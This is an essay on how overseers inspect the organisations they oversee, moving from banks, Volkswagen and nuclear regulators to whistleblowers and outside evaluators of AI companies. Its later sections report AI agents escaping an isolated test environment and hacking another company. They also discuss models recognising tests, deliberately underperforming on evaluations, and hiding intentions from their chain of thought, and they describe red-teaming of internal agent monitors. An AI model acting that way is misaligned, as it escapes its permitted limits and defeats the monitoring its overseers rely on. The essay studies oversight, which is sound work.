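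*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares federal and state examiners, who take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule and so judge the same banks. The federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often. The state examiners' leniency seemed to come mostly from concern for the local economy, and the researchers found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained it.

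Moving inspectors off site to keep them independent may lose more information than it gains in toughness. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) found that after the OCC closed local offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt and risk than similar banks nearby. A better compromise is probably to keep resident inspectors in place, rotate them, and have outsiders regularly repeat some of their work. The same choice arises for evaluators placed inside AI companies.

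### When the car recognizes the test

Even an alert inspector with full access can be fooled by something that behaves differently when inspected. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could make them do this. American regulators tested cars in a laboratory, running them on rollers through a standard sequence of speeds. The software monitored signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls fully on when these signals matched a test and reduced them on the road.

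In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads, including on a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted five to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met it on the road too.

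For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for its diesel cars' high emissions. The explanation was plausible enough to delay regulators, because hills, traffic and weather do affect emissions. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel models. The threat was credible because drivers could easily buy other cars.

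The researchers succeeded because they measured the cars in conditions that the software did not detect as a test. More inspectors in the laboratory would not have helped. Some AI models can also detect tests, which makes their evaluations similarly hard to interpret.

Inspectors can see a nuclear plant's corroded lid directly, but when they watch a drill, they see staff who may have prepared for it. In *force-on-force* exercises, mock attackers test a plant's guards. The NRC has led these exercises, but Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the companies that operate the plants will run them while the NRC observes. Inspectors will still see every drill, but the companies will presumably have more influence over how hard it is.

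### Fewer inspection hours

The change to security drills is part of a wider reduction in inspections. A 2024 law required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on the industry. On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved changes that cut routine inspection hours by about 38%. If the cut applies evenly, a typical site with two reactors will go from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), calls these the biggest revisions since the current program began in 2000 and puts the separate cut to security inspections at 50%.

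The NRC plans to keep at least two residents at every site, so the cuts fall mainly on visits by specialists. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), which records the commissioners' decision, says that residents will take over some of the specialists' work after extra training. A 175-hour engineering inspection will happen every three years instead of every year. These changes reduce inspectors' attention to the plants more than their access to them. At Davis-Besse, the residents had access and saw the rust, but they lacked someone who knew what it meant.

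Slides by Obadina and Siwy, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, suggest that the staff had wanted to check how plants find and fix their own problems only when something prompted it. The commissioners instead kept a scheduled inspection every three years, but with two inspectors rather than four. It averages 35 hours a year and covers only the company's *corrective action program*, its internal system for recording and fixing faults.

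The agency will therefore rely more on companies to find their own problems. This works well if they record them honestly and thoroughly. GAO noted that employees at Davis-Besse did not always log faults, because whoever logged one often had to fix it.

The commissioners also changed the threshold at which inspectors formally document minor findings. The NRC staff point out that companies must still correct these problems, but at least one employee formally disagreed with this part of the plan. If inspectors record fewer small problems, a pattern like the one at Davis-Besse will be harder to see.

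### The case for the cuts, and against them

The main argument for the cuts is that plants have become safer. The staff found that events that raised the risk of core damage had fallen by about 60% since 2000, and that emergency shutdowns were about half as frequent as before. Serious inspection findings since 2015 were about 70% below the average for 2000 to 2014, although part of that drop came from a change in how the agency scored security problems. The shutdown figures are the most convincing, because a company can hardly hide an emergency shutdown, whereas the number of findings depends on how hard inspectors look.

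In a video that Nilsen describes, Jeremy Groom, who was acting head of the NRC's reactor office, told staff that the agency spends a lot of time on security, radiation protection and emergency planning, where plants now have good practices and inspectors find few problems. He said these inspections "don't yield a lot of safety benefit". If he is right, moving those hours elsewhere would do little harm to safety.

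Critics reply that plants may perform well because inspectors are watching. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists made this point about an earlier round of proposed cuts, in Truthdig's *Nuclear Agency Weighs Reducing Inspections to Cut Costs*. The Gujarat audits give his argument some support, since the dirtiest plants there polluted less once auditors began reporting accurately. Davis-Besse is another reason for caution, because it was performing well by the NRC's own measures while acid was eating through its reactor lid. Good averages are therefore weak evidence against a rare, hidden fault.

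An NRC employee who spoke to Nilsen did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but thought inspectors would miss things and more staff would leave. Commissioner Crowell expects "interns and fellows" to replace the senior specialists the agency has already lost. FedScoop reports that the White House's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more jobs. In their decision, the commissioners describe the agency's focus as shifting "from oversight to licensing".

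The commissioners ordered a review of the combined effects of the changes and said they could readjust the inspection program if safety declined significantly. However, fewer inspections will probably produce fewer findings even if plants become less safe. A fairer test would keep the old, longer inspections at a few randomly chosen plants and compare their findings with the companies' own reports.

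## Whistleblowers and leaks

An overseer that cuts its own inspections has to rely on others to notice and report trouble. Some people think overseers already learn about serious misconduct mainly from insiders and outsiders rather than from their own reviews. Several cases fit this claim. Newspaper reports led to the Church Committee, and journalists suspected Wirecard long before its auditor did. Other cases don't fit. The Justice Department's Inspector General found the FBI's errors by reviewing the files, and the surveillance court learned about the NSA's alert list from the government's own notices.

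In *authorized whistleblowing*, an insider reports misconduct to someone legally entitled to hear about it, such as a regulator or an inspector general. In *leaking*, an insider gives information to someone not entitled to it, usually a journalist. In *accidental discovery*, someone finds a problem without setting out to expose it. For example, the workers who found the hole in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were there to repair a nozzle.

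### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, compares two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In *police-patrol* oversight, Congress examines, on its own initiative, a sample of an agency's work for violations. In *fire-alarm* oversight, Congress sets rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and seek a remedy, and it steps in when someone complains.

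McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that turns out to be fine and misses whatever falls outside its sample. With alarms, people with a grievance do most of the searching at their own expense, and the member of Congress gets the credit for helping them.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems, works only if those outsiders can see the problems. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows about it and can write to his representative. The people whose telephone records the NSA collected couldn't complain because they didn't know about the collection. Zegart raises this objection about intelligence oversight. Nearly everyone who can see a secret program works for the agency or one of its contractors, and they may go to prison for telling an outsider.

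### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best data on who exposes misconduct come from business. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed them. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, the media for 13%, industry regulators for 13%, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%.

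The auditors and the SEC, whose job was to check companies, together found about as many frauds as employees did. This supports a weaker claim than the one at the start of this section. Insiders catch many frauds that official reviewers miss, but no group found more than a fifth of the frauds, and regulators of particular industries found as many as journalists.

Money seems to motivate employees to expose fraud. Under American law, someone who exposes fraud against the government can collect a share of the money recovered, and health care companies bill the government heavily. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

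Tips exposed 43% of the 1,921 fraud cases in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal audits exposed 14% of the cases and external audits 3%. But most of the cases involved people stealing from their employers, often in amounts too small for an external auditor to consider material.

### Counting the frauds that nobody found

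These figures cover only the frauds that somebody exposed. They can't show who would have found the rest, and they probably understate the value of routine reviews. If an auditor notices that a client has overstated its sales and makes the client correct the figure before publication, no scandal follows and the case never enters the data. The data also omit frauds that managers decided not to attempt because they expected an audit.

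In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, as a natural experiment to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors in 2002, whether or not they had done anything wrong. The new auditors had good reason to distrust Andersen's work, and investors and journalists also examined these companies more closely.

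Suppose that 9% of Andersen's former clients and 9% of other companies were committing fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former clients. If ordinary scrutiny exposed fraud at only 3% of the other companies, it caught one-third of the fraud there. The 9% and 3% are illustrative, but one-third is close to the researchers' estimate.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, ordinary scrutiny catches a larger share of fraud than the estimate suggests. A check of earlier years found no such difference. If the extra scrutiny also missed some frauds, the true detection rate is below one-third. Employees, journalists, auditors and regulators together seem to miss most corporate fraud, so an overseer can't take the absence of complaints as good evidence that nothing is wrong.

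### The TEPCO inspection records

In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric, wrote to Japan's nuclear regulator about the Fukushima Daiichi plant. He reported that in 1989, when General Electric was a contractor for the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), his team had found cracks in a steam dryer, which removes moisture from a reactor's steam. He said that TEPCO had concealed the cracks and that his team had edited the inspection video at TEPCO's request. General Electric had since laid him off.

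The regulator told TEPCO to check its own reactors instead of sending inspectors itself, Norimitsu Onishi and Ken Belson reported in the *New York Times* in 2011. It also gave TEPCO Sugaoka's name, although Japan had just passed a law to protect people who reported nuclear violations. According to the *Times*, the disclosure effectively shut him out of the industry.

TEPCO kept running its reactors for two more years. The inquiry widened after General Electric began to cooperate and pointed to other suspicious records. In August 2002, the regulator announced 29 suspected cases of falsification at three plants. Some involved cracks in the steel shrouds around reactor cores, and these cracks were more serious than the ones Sugaoka had reported. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

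Sugaoka's letter gave the regulator a specific place to look, which it had lacked. The regulator then wasted much of that advantage by referring the question back to TEPCO, the company it oversaw. General Electric's help was more useful because General Electric had its own records of the work, which TEPCO couldn't rewrite.

Japan's rules had also given TEPCO a reason to hide cracks. They effectively expected old equipment to meet the standards for new equipment, so even a harmless crack could mean a long shutdown. After the scandal, Japan introduced standards for judging which cracks a plant could safely tolerate, and tightened the law on companies' own inspections. In 2007 TEPCO admitted to more falsified data that the scandal had not exposed, some of it from the 1970s. The cracks did not cause the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, which followed a tsunami.

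### What Snowden's leak changed

In June 2013, the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to give its customers' call records to the NSA. Snowden had copied the order, along with a huge number of other documents.

The surveillance court and the intelligence committees already knew about the telephone program, so the leak mattered mostly because it let other people challenge the program. Four months earlier, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could use the leaked order to show that the NSA was collecting its records.

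In May 2015, a federal appeals court that had heard both sides ruled in the ACLU's case that the law had never authorized the bulk collection. The NSA had told the court that the program was essential, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had found no case in which it made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in the USA FREEDOM Act, which also created the panel of amici.

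Some overseers did learn new facts from the leak. Feinstein had not received the NSA's internal audit of its privacy violations until the *Washington Post* asked her staff about it. That October, after reports that the NSA had monitored the German chancellor's phone, she said the agencies had not satisfactorily informed her committee about some surveillance.

In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee reported that Snowden had taken 1.5 million documents, most of which had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, and had caused "tremendous damage" to national security. Intelligence officials also said terrorists had changed how they communicated. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the documents, disputed several of the committee's claims about Snowden.

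Outsiders can't properly weigh these claims because the detailed damage assessments are classified and the agencies that wrote them had a strong incentive to emphasize the harm. Some serious harm is still likely, since many of the documents described spying on foreign governments. Snowden could have exposed the telephone program with far fewer documents.

Snowden's critics also say that he should have gone to the intelligence committees. That would have protected the secrets, but the committees already knew about the telephone program. An authorized channel is of little use when the people who receive the complaint already have the facts and can't act on them. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act within weeks of the leaks, and he has lived in Russia ever since.

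### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine some of its internal records. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the company's main technical contact for their investigation, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the incident. On October 1, OpenAI fired both of them and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

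*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished in Hindustan Times, describes the leak inquiry that preceded the dismissals. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's security staff suspected that the three dismissed researchers had passed design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher working with METR. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

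The three fired researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said he had heard he was talking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, which she had asked it to remove almost a year earlier.

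OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders wrote that three fired safety researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. The leaders did not say what that breach was. Their statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

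The public evidence isn't enough to settle this dispute. AI companies have designs worth protecting, and an employee who sends work messages through an unapproved app makes it harder to check what he shared. The disappearing messages might also have cleared the three. OpenAI presumably has records of its own investigation, so its silence is some evidence against it, but fairly weak evidence, because an employer can have legal and privacy reasons for withholding such records.

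Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees now have to guess what they can safely tell an evaluator. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, says the three had asked OpenAI to state clearly how its staff could work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would help honest employees and make real breaches easier to prove.

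### What OpenAI had not told Congress

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, their letter cited the *New York Times* in stating that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives had reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

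Rep. Greg Casar had already asked OpenAI about the breach in August. His office called the reply insufficient and complained that the company had not released the logs he requested. According to the lawmakers, the reply also did not mention the employees' warnings. If so, members of Congress who had questioned the company directly still learned an important fact from the press.

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Under the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, employees who are not on an approved list can contact the assessors, but the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Using that route to report a problem in confidence would be a considerable risk. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

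California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on the same day. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the full extent of the company's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI answered that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. The suit concerns the breach, not the dismissals, but it could force OpenAI to produce internal documents that a letter from Congress did not obtain.

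### What whistleblower laws protect

OpenAI had faced similar complaints before. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. The company backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC about the company's restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements (Press Herald, 2024).

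Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not illegal yet. Newer laws and bills try to fill this gap:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues inside the company |
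| EU whistleblower directive, which the AI Act applies to its own rules | Current and former workers, contractors and others with work ties to the company | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a specific danger to the public | Federal authorities, Congress and managers |

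California's law protects the narrowest group of people. Late amendments reduced who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer outside the safety teams who finds a problem by chance may not qualify, and a contractor in Sugaoka's position probably wouldn't.

The law also sets a high threshold for danger, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law. Before the breach, an employee warning about poor monitoring would therefore have had to argue that it could lead to something much worse.

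The European directive is broader and protects some disclosures to the press. For example, it can cover a worker who reported a breach through official channels and got no adequate response in time, or who reasonably believed there was an imminent danger to the public. It is less clear how far the directive would help someone working in San Francisco.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current staff, former employees and contractors, and would cover some dangers that are not illegal.

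None of these measures clearly protects an employee who speaks informally to an outside evaluator such as METR, which is neither a public authority nor the employee's manager. Lawmakers could fix this by naming qualified evaluators as permitted recipients of safety information and requiring them to keep trade secrets confidential.

### Relying on people to speak up

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues for putting real effort into this kind of accountability because AI is moving too fast to wait for legislation. He says companies respond to criticism because they fear losing talented staff who come to see them as the bad guys. In Kokotajlo's case, publicity worked faster than any law would have.

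But this pressure is irregular, and a company can weaken it. Suppose 20 people know about a serious problem, and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. If a colleague's dismissal lowers each person's chance to 1%, the chance of any report falls to about 18%. If the company instead lets only five people know about the problem, each still with a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance of any report is about 14%. A company can therefore suppress most reports without threatening anyone, just by restricting who knows what, and it may have honest security reasons for doing so.

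Overseers can also waste the reports they get. Germany's financial supervisor filed a complaint against the journalists who questioned Wirecard's accounts, and Japan's nuclear regulator passed Sugaoka's allegation to TEPCO. Some caution is reasonable, because an informant may be mistaken or have a grudge. The overseer should check the claim against evidence that the overseen party doesn't control, without revealing who made it.

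Routine reviews can make speaking up safer. If an evaluator privately interviews 30 randomly chosen employees every few months, a manager who is later asked a difficult question can't easily tell who prompted it. The interviews also reach people who would answer a direct question honestly but would never risk their careers by volunteering the same facts.

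## Outside evaluators in AI companies

An *evaluator* is an outside organization that assesses an AI company's models or safety practices. It usually needs the company's consent to see anything that isn't public, so the two sides have to agree on terms. The most important terms are what the evaluator may see, whom it may question, what it may publish, and who chooses and pays it.

A single weakness in a reviewer's access, independence or freedom to speak can spoil a review. KPMG worked hard at Wirecard but never saw the original bank records. Britain's special advocates read secret evidence but can't freely ask the people they represent about it. Senator Wyden knew about the NSA's telephone program but couldn't tell the public. Auditors in Gujarat could take as many samples as they wanted, but they were chosen and paid by the plants they audited.

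METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has the fullest public record of any outside evaluator. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need fees from the companies it assesses.

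An outside evaluator can depend on an AI company without taking its money, because it still needs the company's permission to investigate. When METR and Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face break-in, they worried that a harsh process might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. To their credit, they acknowledged that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. They stood by their findings.

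### The assurance checklist

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as corrupting the training data of future models, that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its team received the unredacted report, a draft critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of the company's danger thresholds.

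All of this information came from Anthropic, so METR needed a way to learn what was missing. METR listed the assumptions behind its judgment and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one, with a brief explanation. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that quietly reduced the abilities under test. Another was that the model had never been seen deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The list also included a catch-all assumption that Anthropic knew of nothing else researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities. METR calls this list an *assurance checklist* and asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers.

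The checklist is a clever way to address omissions, because a company that confirms a false assumption has made a false statement that some of its staff may recognize. KPMG asked Wirecard's management for a similar declaration and did not get one. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers, so outsiders know only the questions.

One reply turned out to be wrong. METR had asked about training pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A model penalized in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and its reasoning will then look innocent whatever it does. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

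As with the NSA's alert list, the people answering the question seem not to have known the answer. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding the information. METR had no independent evidence that the first reply was wrong, and found the mistake only by asking a follow-up question on a point it already considered important. A less expert reviewer would probably have accepted the reply.

METR also wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview provides only limited reassurance. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into one model than another.

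METR compared the public version of the report with the original to assess Anthropic's redactions. It asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the balance between secrecy and openness was reasonable, and whether any removed passage was material to METR's disagreements. The redactions were small, Anthropic marked each one in place, and METR thought they were justified. Only one group of redactions, about the differences between models, was material to METR's assessment, and METR got Anthropic to describe it in general terms.

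A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of the reasoning. For instance, it thought Anthropic was overconfident in ruling out that the model had recognized that it was being tested. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had improved its report in response to the draft.

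METR said that its practices at the time "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". A developer that wanted to deceive METR could have given false answers on the checklist and waited for friendly volunteers. The review is good evidence about a company if that company was trying to cooperate.

### More reviews, and some direct tests

The next review followed a similar process. METR read the unredacted February 11 version of a report on the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic then revised the report. METR reviewed the revision as well and published both reviews in March. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had seen five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions.

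In May, METR was more critical. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its argument that there was little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating AI research. The report had no marked redactions for METR to assess, but it relied on evidence that the public couldn't see. Counting redactions would therefore have given a misleading idea of how open the report was, because a company can also keep evidence private by leaving it out.

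METR's willingness to publish this criticism counts against the simplest worry about evaluators, that they will say whatever preserves their access. Anthropic did not cut off METR's access afterward. In October, METR reviewed another Anthropic risk report. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

These reviews mostly analyze evidence that the company already had. METR has also produced new evidence, which Buck distinguishes as a separate job. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI, and METR reported in October that they had also found several weaknesses. Direct tests like these depend much less on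 the company's honesty, because the evaluators can see for themselves whether an attack gets past the monitor. But the tests cover only the systems that the company lets evaluators attack.

The widest exercise so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

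An evaluator that puts the same questions to four companies at once can notice when one of them gives an unusually vague answer. A voluntary exercise is weaker because companies decide whether to take part. If a participant can also leave quietly before publication, readers can't distinguish a company that left because of bad findings from one that never joined. This is Dye's problem again, since companies with bad findings can hide among those with nothing to report. An evaluator could largely solve it by announcing the participants at the start.

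### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its most ambitious assessment, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors might reach dangerous capabilities before it or anyone else is prepared for them.

The data METR saw included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and records of code. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to extracts from its report in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The agreed scope of the interviews was wide but excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

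Fifteen interviews are far more likely than one to reveal a serious problem with a company's account. If one relevant employee in ten knew of such a problem and would mention it if asked, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of revealing it, and 15 would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵). However, neither set of interviewees was chosen at random, and an agreed list of excluded topics could rule out the question that would reveal the problem.

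On November 5, METR published its main finding, an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress in the year since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

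METR was confident that the current acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, a figure METR considers very uncertain. Employees thought AI was helping them far more than that. In informal polls, users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company equally.

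An outsider could not have reached the same result from public information. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that the company had not released. METR also compared Anthropic's August public risk report with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. The Senate committee staff had used the same method on the CIA, but their study took years, whereas METR finished within about three months of the public report.

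### What readers have to take on trust

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information in it, and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

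In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a tradeoff.

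The second reason is a good one. A study of why one company is moving so fast is bound to contain much more advice for its competitors than the 2025 report on sabotage did. So the growth in redactions between the two does not show that Anthropic has become more secretive in general. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and a reader of the public version cannot tell whether it is the real one.

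It is unclear what Anthropic would have wanted to hide, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress may attract investors as well as alarm regulators. It would be a mistake in this case to assume that the missing evidence is unfavorable to Anthropic, because METR read it and was free to announce a worse conclusion.

The evidence was hard to interpret even for people who had read all of it. METR acknowledged that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together, and that its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Other experts can't examine the same data and debate what it means, as they normally would. Infobae reports that METR said the public must trust its judgment more than is ideal.

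It would help if another evaluator, or a cleared government scientist, read the unredacted report and published a page on whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, without revealing any of the evidence. Thezvi takes up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should ask for the full report. A subpoena would also get the evidence to people Anthropic did not choose.

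### The dispute over publication

The terms of the next round were already being negotiated while METR was working on this assessment. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company for long periods, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

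But in private, Reuters' sources said, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, because they feared that trade secrets would leak to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said it did not fit all of its discussions, and that previous evaluators had controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Most companies use similar terms with their suppliers,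 but suppliers aren't normally responsible for telling the public whether a customer is dangerous.

A company can reasonably want to know which files an outsider copies. But if an employee watches the evaluators, staff will speak to them less freely, particularly after OpenAI dismissed a researcher whose job had included talking to METR. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews, prompt publication, and disclosure of the limits on an evaluator's access. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter that also asked for protection from retaliation.

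The next day, Anthropic announced three tiers of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them roughly as follows:

| Tier | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More internal information | Its findings, without approval, subject to redactions that it can publicly challenge |
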